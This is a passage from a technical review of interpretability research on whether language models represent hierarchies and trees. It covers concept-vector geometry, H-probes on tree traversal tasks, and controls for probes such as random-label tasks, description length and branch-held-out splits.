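−0.3 / √(n/m − 0.4)
```

which is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Shuffled vectors thus behave as the subset effect implies, and real ones don't. This is good evidence that the right angles in Gemma depend on meaning and not just on nested word lists.

But the kind of meaning required may be very simple. Suppose any two animal words have a cosine of 0.1, whether they are two birds or a bird and a fish, so that the vectors contain no subcategories. With 100 words selected for the parent and 40 for the child, including 28 in both, the cosine for averages is −0.06. If the words had no similarity, it would be −0.21. The slight resemblance among all animals offsets most of the effect of the missing words, so even a random subset of animals would nearly pass as a child of "animal". Testing such subsets as false children with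 Park and colleagues' estimator would show how much of the result depends on real subcategories.

The comparison of sibling concepts is better evidence of a taxonomy. The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" have a substantial positive cosine, and cosines across the noun hierarchy roughly follow distance in WordNet. After shuffling, a parent and child still have similar vectors because they share words, but sibling vectors become nearly perpendicular. Nested word lists therefore can't explain the similarity between siblings that share few or no words.

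### Averages in other layers

Whitening the unembedding vectors gives coordinates only for the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. LHE's maps use activations from the middle layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern at every layer of the vision and language models they studied. They represent each concept by the average of its members. A child and its parent have a cosine of about 0.72, and the difference between them is nearly perpendicular to the parent. Two siblings' differences from their parent have a cosine of about −0.30.

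Averaging alone can produce these last two results. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the children's differences from it add up to zero, so their inner products with the parent average to zero, whatever the vectors are. If k such differences are equally long and equally far apart, each pair has a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. The argument is exact only if the parent's average gives its children equal weight, but it explains how the pattern could appear at every layer without being evidence of how the layers work.

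### Co-occurrence as an explanation

Even if the right angles reflect meaning, they need not exist because they make steering work. Nava and Wyart propose that they result from how often words appear near each other in text. They measure association by comparing P, the probability that two words occur near each other, with E, the value expected if the words were independent:

```
association = (P − E) / ((P + E)/2)
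```

This co-occurrence measure is 0 for independent words, 0.67 for words that co-occur twice as often as expected, and never more than 2. In English Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with the WordNet distance between two words. It also falls with distance among pairs whose last common ancestor is at the same depth, so the ancestor's depth alone doesn't explain the trend.

Word2vec, the family of methods that includes Skip-gram, learns vectors whose inner products approximate a table of such associations. If association depends only on tree distance, one can work out the vectors' principal components from the tree. Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for complete binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children, and extend the main results to trees with more children per node.

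According to the first theorem, every component can be chosen to be either a level component or a split component. A level component has the same value for all words at the same depth. A split component belongs to one node and has opposite values on that node's two branches and zero everywhere else. This follows from the tree's symmetry. For example, "bird" and "fish" are equally far from "plant", so a component with opposite values for the two cancels out at "plant".

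The second theorem orders the components by strength. If association is positive and falls with distance, the strongest component is a level component with the same sign for every word. Among the split components, the strongest one at each node is at least as strong as the strongest one at any node below it. A split nearer the root separates larger groups of words, whose associations add up.

The pattern appears in a tree of seven words, where "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart fitted an exponential curve in which each further step in the tree multiplies the association by 0.29. With that curve, the four strongest components are as follows.

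| Word | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Share of total squared length | 25% | 20% | 13% | 13% |

Component 2 separates plants from animals, and components 3 and 4 separate flower from tree and bird from fish. These last two are equally strong, so real data may show any mixture of them, such as a component that separates flower and bird from tree and fish. A fifth component, almost as strong, contrasts "organism" with the four words at the bottom of the hierarchy. Vectors built from co-occurrence alone can therefore contain a direction for depth as well as directions for branches.

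### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled complete binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root words. They compared the theory with word2vec-style vectors, which they computed directly from the Wikipedia associations, and with Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors. They measured agreement using the subspace overlap described earlier for LHE's maps, applied to the strongest components.

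For both kinds of vector, the overlap with the theory was well above that of two baselines. One assigned vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary. The other, stricter baseline shuffled the 15 vectors within each tree, so scoring above it also rules out the possibility that any 15 related words would match the theory equally well. Most of the 144 root words of smaller, seven-word trees also scored above the stricter baseline. In Gemma, the result also held without whitening, unlike the right angles reported by Park and colleagues.

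Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' cosine test to vectors calculated from tree distances and the fitted curve, without a language model or individual word statistics. They used the same estimator and the same independent 70 percent selections. The cosines were again close to 0 for true parents and far from 0 for random parents. They varied more than Gemma's, and even without noise the angles for true parents were only approximately 90 degrees.

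The overlap was far lower for activations inside the network than for unembedding vectors, though still above the baselines. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words, such as "Animal", and took the activations from the middle layer. They chose not to search for the best layer or prompt, which may partly explain the drop. Their theory also doesn't yet explain how training shapes a modern language model, and they excluded ambiguous words, which a model has to interpret from context.

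### Geometry without a mechanism

Nava and Wyart agree with Park and colleagues that unembedding vectors have hierarchical geometry, but deny that this is evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchy. Their calculation supports their denial, because if a table of associations is enough to produce the cosines, observing those cosines in Gemma can't show that Gemma does more than reflect the table.

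The calculation shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it is the only cause in a trained model. The conclusion that the organization may be useful for function but is not driven by it therefore goes further than the calculation supports. Next-word prediction rewards a model for putting related words together, and could also reward the model for separating "which animal" from "whether an animal" in texts where only one of them matters. Both pressures could produce similar vectors.

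Park and colleagues' steering results don't establish whether this geometry is part of a mechanism for hierarchy. The last layer multiplies the activation by the unembedding vectors, so adding any direction that separates animal words from plant words to that activation will change their relative probabilities. This would also be true if the vectors came from word2vec. A mechanism for hierarchy would involve earlier layers, which might, for instance, infer from "a dax is a bird" that a dax is also an animal. Word statistics from training can't provide the position of an invented word in a taxonomy, or of a numbered node in a tree that first appears in the prompt.

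## Do models represent trees while they reason?

In the main task for which Dawes and colleagues built H-probes, each prompt contains a drawing of a complete binary tree with 3 or 7 randomly numbered nodes, such as this one:

```
        5
      /   \
     0     3
    / \   / \
   6   2 4   1
```

Half of the 1,000 prompts name two nodes and half name three. The model must visit the named nodes in order by the shortest route along the edges and list every node on the way. For example, the correct answer for going from 6 to 2 and then to 4 is 6 0 2 0 5 3 4, which passes through 0 twice.

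### Fitting the H-probes

Dawes and colleagues gave the task to three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), which write out long chains of intermediate steps, and to three chat models of similar size from the Qwen1.5 family. Each model could write up to 2,000 tokens and had to end with a line containing only the path. The probes use the activations at the node numbers in that last line. By then, the model may already have written the path in its reasoning and only need to copy it.

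The researchers first apply principal component analysis to each layer and keep 10 components, which hold about 90 percent of the variance in most layers. The distance probe projects these 10 numbers to at most five dimensions. It is trained so that the unsquared distance between two projected points approximates the number of edges between their nodes. The structural probe uses squared distance instead. Without squaring, the distances can't match a branching tree exactly. The depth probe uses ridge regression, which fits one weight per component and penalises large weights. As a baseline, the researchers fit the same probes to shuffled data.

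| Model | Correct paths (%) | Squared error of distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9 | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The table gives test results for the best layer, usually a middle or later one. Dawes and colleagues chose that layer by its test score, so the figures are slightly optimistic. The distance probe did best on the two models that usually solve the task, and it fitted correctly solved examples better than failed ones. Depth was only weakly recoverable in every model, including the 14B reasoning model.

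Retraining the probes on five subsets of the data produced similar subspaces. The researchers also applied the probes, without retraining, to trees of depth 3 and 4, some with up to half of their nodes missing. The distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3, which was not much lower than on the small trees.

### Distance in the tree or position in the answer

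On a path that never turns back, the tree distance between two nodes equals the gap between their positions in the written answer. In 6 0 5 3 4, for example, nodes 6 and 3 are three edges and three places apart. A probe could therefore predict distances from position alone, and evidence from other tasks makes this plausible. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a low-rank subspace that encodes the order of entities and attributes in a text. Changing the activations in that subspace changed which attribute the model assigned to which entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a similar subspace for the order of entities and relations in five domains and two model families.

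Position would also explain why distance transferred much better than depth. Positions along a line don't depend on the size of the tree, and plain distances on a line fit them exactly. But depth falls and then rises along the path from one leaf to another, so no linear function of position can match it.

The gap between two nodes in the sequence can differ from their distance in the tree only when a traversal has three named nodes and its path turns back. In 6 0 2 0 5 3 4, the two mentions of 0 are two places apart but have a tree distance of zero, and 6 and 5 are four places apart but only two edges apart. The numbers of examples that Dawes and colleagues report for each tree size match uniform sampling from all possible routes, which would make about 79 percent of three-node traversals turn back. Gap and distance are still equal for 73 percent of all pairs of nodes in the data, because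 many paths don't turn back, and those that do consist of two direct stretches, within which the two measures are equal.

These proportions allow a rough check. If every path were correct and every pair counted equally, always guessing the average distance would give a squared error of 0.88, and the best prediction from the gap alone would give 0.62. (The four weakest models have errors above 0.88, but most of their paths are wrong and so contain other distances.) The probe for the 14B reasoning model reached 0.40, so it probably uses more than the gap. But combining the gap with whether the two numbers are the same could reduce the error to 0.30 without any other information about the tree, so the quality of the fit doesn't settle whether the activations contain tree distance.

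Dawes and colleagues show seven traversals with backtracking in which the projected points resemble the tree, but they chose these examples for their quality. Their tests with a shuffled baseline, five training subsets and larger trees don't distinguish tree distance from position, because a probe for position would pass all three. Scoring only the pairs whose tree distance differs from their gap in position would be more informative.

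### Neighbours in a walk

Even that score might not be enough, because consecutive nodes in a written path are always neighbours in the tree. The same problem arose in *ICLR* (in-context learning of representations, 2025), a study of random walks. It gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of words from random walks on a grid or ring, with each word assigned to one place. As the sequence grew, the words' activations came to be arranged like the grid, and the model predicted valid next steps.

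*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler cause. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and some of them copy from the token directly before. In a random walk, the previous word is a neighbour of the current one, so this copying mixes the activations of neighbours. Taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce the grid. Switching off the 32 heads that most strongly copy from the previous token disrupted the grid in Llama and lowered accuracy from about 90 to 30 percent. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85 percent.

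A small calculation shows how this could affect H-probes. Suppose each node has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and each step of the sequence 6 0 2 0 5 3 4 is represented by the current node's vector plus half of the preceding node's. The squared distance is 1.5 between the first 0 and the 5, and 2.5 between the 5 and the 4. This order matches the tree, where 0 and 5 are one edge apart and 5 and 4 are two, even though the first 0 is farther from the 5 in the sequence than the 4 is. Mixing can therefore produce distances in the tree's order where position would not, without any representation of the whole tree.

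Copying doesn't fully explain how models process random walks, though. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed steps from two competing graphs in one sequence. At intermediate mixtures, both graphs appeared at once in perpendicular subspaces, which is hard to reconcile with copying local steps alone. Transplanting late-layer activations from a sequence that followed one graph almost fully transferred the preference for that graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that models probably infer the structure and copy steps in parallel. But models may make little use of a structure even when it is visible in their activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models encode new meanings defined in a prompt but struggle to apply them in simple tasks.

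### Removing the subspace

Dawes and colleagues tested whether the models use the information the H-probes find. As each model worked, they removed the part of its activations that lay along the distance probe's five directions and the depth probe's single direction. They either let the model write a new answer this way, or forced it along the correct path and measured how much its scores for the next node changed. They used only test examples that the model had originally solved, which left 353 for the 7B reasoning model and 13 for the smallest chat model.

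Removing the H-probe subspace had a larger effect than removing a random subspace of the same size, but random subspaces are a lenient comparison. Six random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space hold about 0.1 percent of the variance. The H-probe directions lie within 10 components that hold about 90 percent, so removing them can take away several hundred times as much variance. Dawes and colleagues also removed an equal number of principal components, which is a harsh comparison because the leading components hold the most variance. Random subspaces within the 10 components would be a better match.

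When Dawes and colleagues kept 50 components of the 14B reasoning model instead of 10, the probes' correlations rose substantially, but removing the fitted subspace changed the model's scores much less. They infer that larger subspaces mix relevant structure with noise, and they chose 10 components as a compromise. Another possible reason is that, with 50 components, the probe can use weak directions that predict distance well but make up little of the activation, so removing them changes little. Either way, the information extends beyond the small subspace used in the ablations, and Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that no low-rank subspace captures all of it.

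### Mathematics problems and benchmark questions

The results are weaker outside the tree task. Dawes and colleagues collected 400 worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from each of two 14B models, the reasoning model and the chat model. The language model that estimated the links between steps could connect a step to several earlier ones, so the result is a directed acyclic graph (one-way links without loops) rather than a tree. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens in each step.

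The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model. Position in the text may help predict depth, which tends to increase as the solution proceeds because a step can depend only on earlier steps. Dawes and colleagues say depth was slightly easier to recover in the chat model because its solutions were shorter and linked each step more often to the one just before it.

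| Part removed | Accuracy lost, reasoning model (points) | Accuracy lost, chat model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The losses are measured on problems that each model had solved before the ablation. The evidence from the reasoning model is weak, because losses of 5.49 and 2.75 points correspond to 20 and 10 answers out of 364, and removing both depth and distance did less harm than removing distance alone. The effect is much larger in the chat model, at 103 answers against 19 out of 305. Dawes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chat model's computation is more fragile, not that it represents hierarchy better.

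HiBench is a benchmark of questions about hierarchies. On 500 of its questions about leaves and common ancestors, the probes for the 14B reasoning model reached a correlation of 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. The model answered only 2 of 83 held-out questions about leaves correctly, so depth can be easy to extract even from a model that usually answers incorrectly.

The ablation could only be informative for questions about common ancestors, of which the model had originally solved 33 out of 82. With the H-probe subspace removed, it solved 17 of those 33 and 16 that it had previously got wrong, so its total stayed at 33. After a random ablation, it solved 24 of the 33 and 11 that it had previously got wrong, for a total of 35. The H-probe subspace clearly affects which questions the model solves, but removing it did not reduce the total.

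### Statements taken out of their order

One way to avoid the position problem is to present each node separately. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles with known proofs. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Gary is kind" and rules such as "Nice people are smart". For every statement in the proof, the model was given the facts and rules followed by that statement alone, and the activations were averaged over the statement's tokens. The order of the proof can't affect these activations, because the proof isn't in the input.

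In Qwen3-14B, linear probes for depth, distance and whether two statements are directly linked all worked best around layer 25 of 40. They did much better than three baselines, which left out the facts and rules, used only the words of each statement, or shuffled the correct labels. However, premises appear word for word in the puzzle and derived statements generally do not, so the probes could separate the two groups by detecting repetition. The baseline without the puzzle text doesn't rule this out, because it removes the repetition along with the logic. But repetition can't order the derived statements among themselves, and the deeper a statement was, the later the layer at which its depth was easiest to recover. This suggests that the probes find more than the division between premises and derived statements.

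Zhong and colleagues also changed the activations of Qwen3-4B after it had written 384 tokens of reasoning, pushing them towards values from which the probes would predict the correct graph. Of 363 continuations of puzzles the model had originally failed, 63 were correct with this change and 47 without it. Two further pushes later in the text raised the 63 to 73. For puzzles the model had originally solved, the number of correct continuations hardly changed. The direction of each push comes from the correct proof, so it may give the model information about the answer beyond the shape of the graph. A comparison with pushes of the same size towards a wrong graph would test how much the shape matters.

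When the nodes are actions, their order can again be a confound. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict whether one action of an AI agent, such as a search, supplies text to a later one. The probe takes the two activations concatenated, so its score is the sum of a term for the earlier action and a term for the later one. This sum can represent how far apart the actions are in the sequence, but not whether the two particular actions match. The study does compare the probe with a decoder that uses only the surface text.

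### Stored links or coordinates

A model doesn't need the depth or distance of every node to find a path. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examined a small network trained on trees given as shuffled lists of edges. The network found the right path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees, starting at the goal and moving from child to parent until it reached the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer network can follow such a path by attending to the current node's parent at each step.

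Networks trained on nested brackets provide similar evidence. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), attention to the bracket that had to be closed next stayed almost perfect on sequences longer and deeper than those in training. On these sequences, the correlations for depth and distance probes fell but stayed positive.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether large models store links or coordinates. They gave 11 open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If the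 activation had marked only a place in the text, the models would still have treated Carol as Beth's daughter, and the link from Alice to Carol would have been broken. Permuting the models' position signals also made little difference. The activations therefore seem to combine a name with a role in the family, at least while the model processes the prompt.

Qin and colleagues tested what a role contains by changing the first clause to "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They took the activations for the second clause, "Beth has daughter Carol", from the changed prompt and put them into the original. If Carol's activation held her position relative to Alice, the models should have called her a sister. In most cases they still answered as if she were a granddaughter, so they must have stored the two links separately and combined them only when asked.

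This result limits what we can expect a probe for global coordinates to find in a prompt, but it doesn't rule out the H-probe results. Dawes and colleagues took activations from the final answer, after the models had a chance to reason in writing, whereas Qin and colleagues allowed no written reasoning and used only three people at a time. The rule also has exceptions. In some conditions, most clearly with family trees, the answers shifted towards the transplanted history, and the activations at relation words such as "daughter" depended on the preceding relation. Qin and colleagues don't know why models use this combined information for some questions and not for others.

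## Which controls rule out a fit produced by the probe or the data?

Suppose we take Llama 3.1 8B's layer-12 activations for 300 places and label a random half of the places. A linear probe has 4,096 weights and only 300 labels to fit. If the activations are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some set of weights fits every label exactly. A probe with those weights separates the two halves perfectly, even though the labels are random.

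In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier with an offset can reproduce every possible labelling of up to 4,097 points, as long as the points are in general position (no three on one line, for example). For 8,194 such points, it can reproduce half of all possible labellings.

A probe can fit the distances in an arbitrary tree, just as it can fit arbitrary labels. A matrix can map 300 linearly independent activations to any 300 positions, including positions that represent a tree exactly. A structural probe with enough rows, fitted to a single random tree of 300 nodes, could therefore match all 44,850 pairwise distances. This means a high training score on a few hundred points is not evidence of structure in the model.

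The risk that the probe memorises its training data differs between the main studies. Dawes and colleagues keep only 10 components of each activation, so their depth probe has ten weights and their distance probe at most 50 numbers, too few to memorise several hundred paths. Hewitt and Manning fit one matrix to a whole corpus, and the usual training portion of the Penn Treebank has 39,832 sentences. Their probe can't memorise each sentence separately, but it can still memorise words, because the same words occur in many sentences.

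### Random labels for familiar words

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't detect this memorising, because most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences.

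*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For instance, "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. The random labels are drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

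The table gives their results for 45 parts of speech and activations from the first layer of ELMo. The last two probes have a hidden layer, an intermediate set of numbers that lets them compute non-linear functions.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
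| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do almost equally well on the real labels, so accuracy on those labels gives no reason to prefer one. But the probe with the large hidden layer also learns 92.8 percent of the random labels, so its 97.3 percent on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe can also memorise a good deal. Restricting its rank lowers its score by only 0.2 points on the real labels and by 7 points on the random ones.

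The probes also make different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with the large hidden layer often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combines two cues, the plural ending and evidence that the word is part of a name, to make a distinction of its own.

In their second task, which is closer to a hierarchy, the probe has to find the head of each word in a sentence. The random version gives each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which uses one matrix to compare two activations, found 89.0 percent of the real heads and 82.4 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 6.6 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 numbers had a selectivity of −0.7 points. They did not test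 the structural probe, but its squared distance contains a bilinear term of the same kind, so it may be able to memorise in a similar way.

Selectivity can be negative because the random task can be easier than the real one. Recalling one of three rules for a word is easier than finding the word's head in a long sentence. Selectivity also changes with the training procedure. When Hewitt and Liang trained the bilinear probe with dropout, randomly switching off 40 percent of its inputs, its selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7 points. Comparing selectivity between probes or layers on one task therefore makes more sense than requiring a fixed minimum for all tasks.

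*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the design of the random control task because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must always have the same label in the control task. The best solution is then to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, so the task doesn't resemble a linguistic one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the score on random labels depends only on the probe. A probe based on prompting reached 74.48 percent on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By selectivity, it would be the worst probe in that study, although the results of another test there were in its favour. Random labels are easier to learn from activations that clearly identify each word, so a low selectivity can reflect the activations as well as the probe.

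*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applies random control labels to probes for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as tense or number, in 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes recovered the inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer in most languages, while accuracy for the dictionary form declined from the early layers to the late ones. The random labels are a better control for inflection than for dictionary forms, because a probe has to memorise links such as "went" to "go" word by word, much as it memorises random labels. Low selectivity for dictionary forms would therefore not show that they are missing from the activations.

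### Random labels in a taxonomy

Taxonomies have the same difficulty, since Japan's region is also a fixed property of its name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. In a taxonomy, whether that follows depends on how researchers assign the random labels.

If we assign each city a region at random and test the probe on new cities, the probe will score at chance however much it can memorise, because the new cities' labels are unrelated to the training labels. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance, so the control adds no information. The control works for sentences because words from the training set reappear in the test set with the same random labels.

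Randomising one level higher is more informative. We assign each country to a random region, and its cities inherit the assignment. The probe can then succeed on new cities by identifying their country. In the toy vectors for the geography example, the third number marks Japan and the fifth marks Turkey. Their sum is 1 for both countries and 0 for China, so it separates the meaningless group "Japan and Turkey" as cleanly as the first number separates Eastern Asia.

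A real model could behave in the same way. If its activations had a separate direction for each of 168 countries, a linear probe could group these directions into any set of regions. Accuracy would be high for both the true and the random regions, so selectivity would be near zero. The model would then represent countries, and the grouping into regions would come from the probe. Testing the probes on cities in countries absent from the probes' training data can help show whether the true regions have their own directions. On these cities, a probe for random regions should fall to chance accuracy, while a probe for true regions might stay above it.

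This control is less useful for LHE, because averaging eight Jacobians to make the map leaves little opportunity to memorise labels. The greater risk with LHE is that a child's name already resembles its parent's.

### Counting bits as well as errors

Accuracy also doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random labels. But when the probe predicted each word's syntactic head, training on fewer sentences also considerably lowered accuracy on the real task.

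Description-length probing turns this idea into a measurement. In the formulation used by *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), a sender and a receiver both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only the sender has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. If both use a probe that assigns probabilities p to the labels, the shortest message that transmits all the labels has length

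```
−log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ)   bits
```

A label with a predicted probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of a quarter takes 2. The total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe, because otherwise a probe that had memorised every label could encode them all in zero bits. In online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train the same probe on the blocks already sent and use it to code the next one, so the sender never has to transmit the probe.

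Suppose there are 16 places and four possible regions. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits to encode, or 32 bits in all. The table compares activations from two layers.

| Labels sent | Probability of the right region, layer A | Bits | Probability of the right region, layer B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 9 to 16 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
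| Total | | 14.6 | | 18.6 |

Probes on both layers eventually predict equally well, but the probe on layer A needs fewer examples to reach that point, which makes its code 4 bits shorter.

The alternative is a variational code, whose length *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes as the length of the encoded labels plus a penalty for the probe's weights. The penalty grows as the distribution of the trained weights moves away from the one assumed before training. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which reuses Hewitt and Liang's data and software, description length removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand. Surface cues are still a problem, because the code will be very short if every child's name contains its parent's.

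The method also bears on whether probes should be simple. Hewitt and Liang recount that supporters of simple probes want to find information that is easy to extract, while opponents reply that a model may store useful properties non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang's own results support both positions. The linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, but the probes with hidden layers found the correct head more often, even after tuning for selectivity (92.8 percent for the best of them, against 91.0 percent for the bilinear probe).

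In studies of hierarchy, testing the claim that a tree is linearly represented requires a linear probe. A better score from a non-linear probe would suggest that the linear form is incomplete. But a linear probe can have a lot of capacity, as the 71.2 percent on random labels shows, so its rank matters too.

### Memorised parents

Another way to test for a hierarchy is to train a classifier to predict whether the second of two words is a broader term for the first. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) found that such classifiers learned which words are typical broader terms, not the relation itself. "Animal" is a broader term for many words, so a classifier can do well by accepting it whatever the first word is.

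A linear classifier that receives the child and parent vectors side by side can only add a number that depends on the child to a number that depends on the parent. The scores for owl–bird and trout–fish therefore have the same sum as the scores for owl–fish and trout–bird, because both sums contain the same four numbers. To classify all four pairs correctly, the classifier would need the first sum to be above twice its threshold and the second to be below it. Since the sums are equal, it must get at least one of the pairs wrong.

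A classifier can reject random wrong pairs, such as owl–Tuesday, just by knowing that "Tuesday" is not a broader term. To reject pairs that combine a real child with the wrong real parent, such as owl–fish, it has to compare the two words, so the test data needs pairs of this kind to expose a classifier that judges the second word alone.

LHE takes the inner product of the child's activation with each parent's concept vector, so it can compare the two. But activations at a layer usually share an average component, which raises the score of any parent whose concept vector points partly along it, whatever the child. Subtracting the average child activation before computing the inner products would remove this bias, and counting how often each parent is predicted would show whether it matters.

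### Splits without shared words or branches

How we split the training and test data determines how much a probe can gain by memorising individual concepts. Suppose we want to predict the tree distances between 100 concepts, which form 4,950 pairs. If we hold out a random fifth of the pairs, nearly every concept in the test set also appears in training. If we hold out 20 concepts instead, 3,160 pairs remain for training. Another 1,600 pairs combine a held-out concept with one from training, and only the remaining 190, which pair two held-out concepts, test the probe entirely on new concepts.

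A random split leaves close relatives of the test words in the training data. A probe trained on "dog" can then place "hunting dog" in the hierarchy just from its similarity to "dog". A stricter split holds out a whole branch, so the training data contains no parents, siblings or cousins of the test concepts, except at the top of the tree.

Sakata and colleagues use this stricter design. For locations, they fit the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test them on Asia and Africa. A map that had memorised European countries would not help find the country of Osaka. The table compares LHE with two other ways to find concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B: a support vector machine and the average activation of a parent's children. It shows the percentage of children assigned to the correct parent, averaged over levels.

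| Method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of children | 41 | 29 | 47 | 35 | 44 |
| Support vector machine | 55 | 36 | 63 | 72 | 55 |
| LHE | 68 | 52 | 89 | 93 | 72 |

The support vector machine can't predict a parent missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues trained it on some of the test examples. It still did worse than LHE in every domain. This comparison shows that LHE reads the activations better, but since all three methods read the same activations, it doesn't show whether the information comes from the model's knowledge of geography or from the spelling of the names.

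A branch split also changes chance accuracy. If the test set contains two continents, always guessing the one with more regions is right at least half the time at the top step, so the correction for chance in the group's level-by-level scores is necessary.

In H-probes, the nodes are numbers, and every number from 0 to 6 occurs in both halves of the data. This does little harm, because the numbers' positions vary from tree to tree. But trees of three nodes allow only 6 numberings and 6 ordered pairs of nodes, which gives 36 different prompts with two named nodes. The data contain 61 such examples, so at least 25 repeat another prompt, and a random split will put some of the copies in both halves. The leak is small, since these examples make up 6 percent of the data. It does not affect the larger trees on which Dawes and colleagues tested the probes without retraining.

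### Sentences that mean nothing

Even a probe that has to handle new words may rely on their meaning instead of the sentence's structure. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "ball", we can guess which words belong together without knowing any grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary sentences, then removed this cue from the test sentences by replacing words with invented ones that look like English. The invented words had the right endings for plurals and tenses, so the grammatical tree stayed the same.

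The experiment with nonsense sentences applied the structural probe and the perceptron probe to the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe computes the same kind of distance as the structural probe but is trained directly to produce a correct minimum spanning tree. On the nonsense sentences, the share of edges it recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined static word vectors with word positions.

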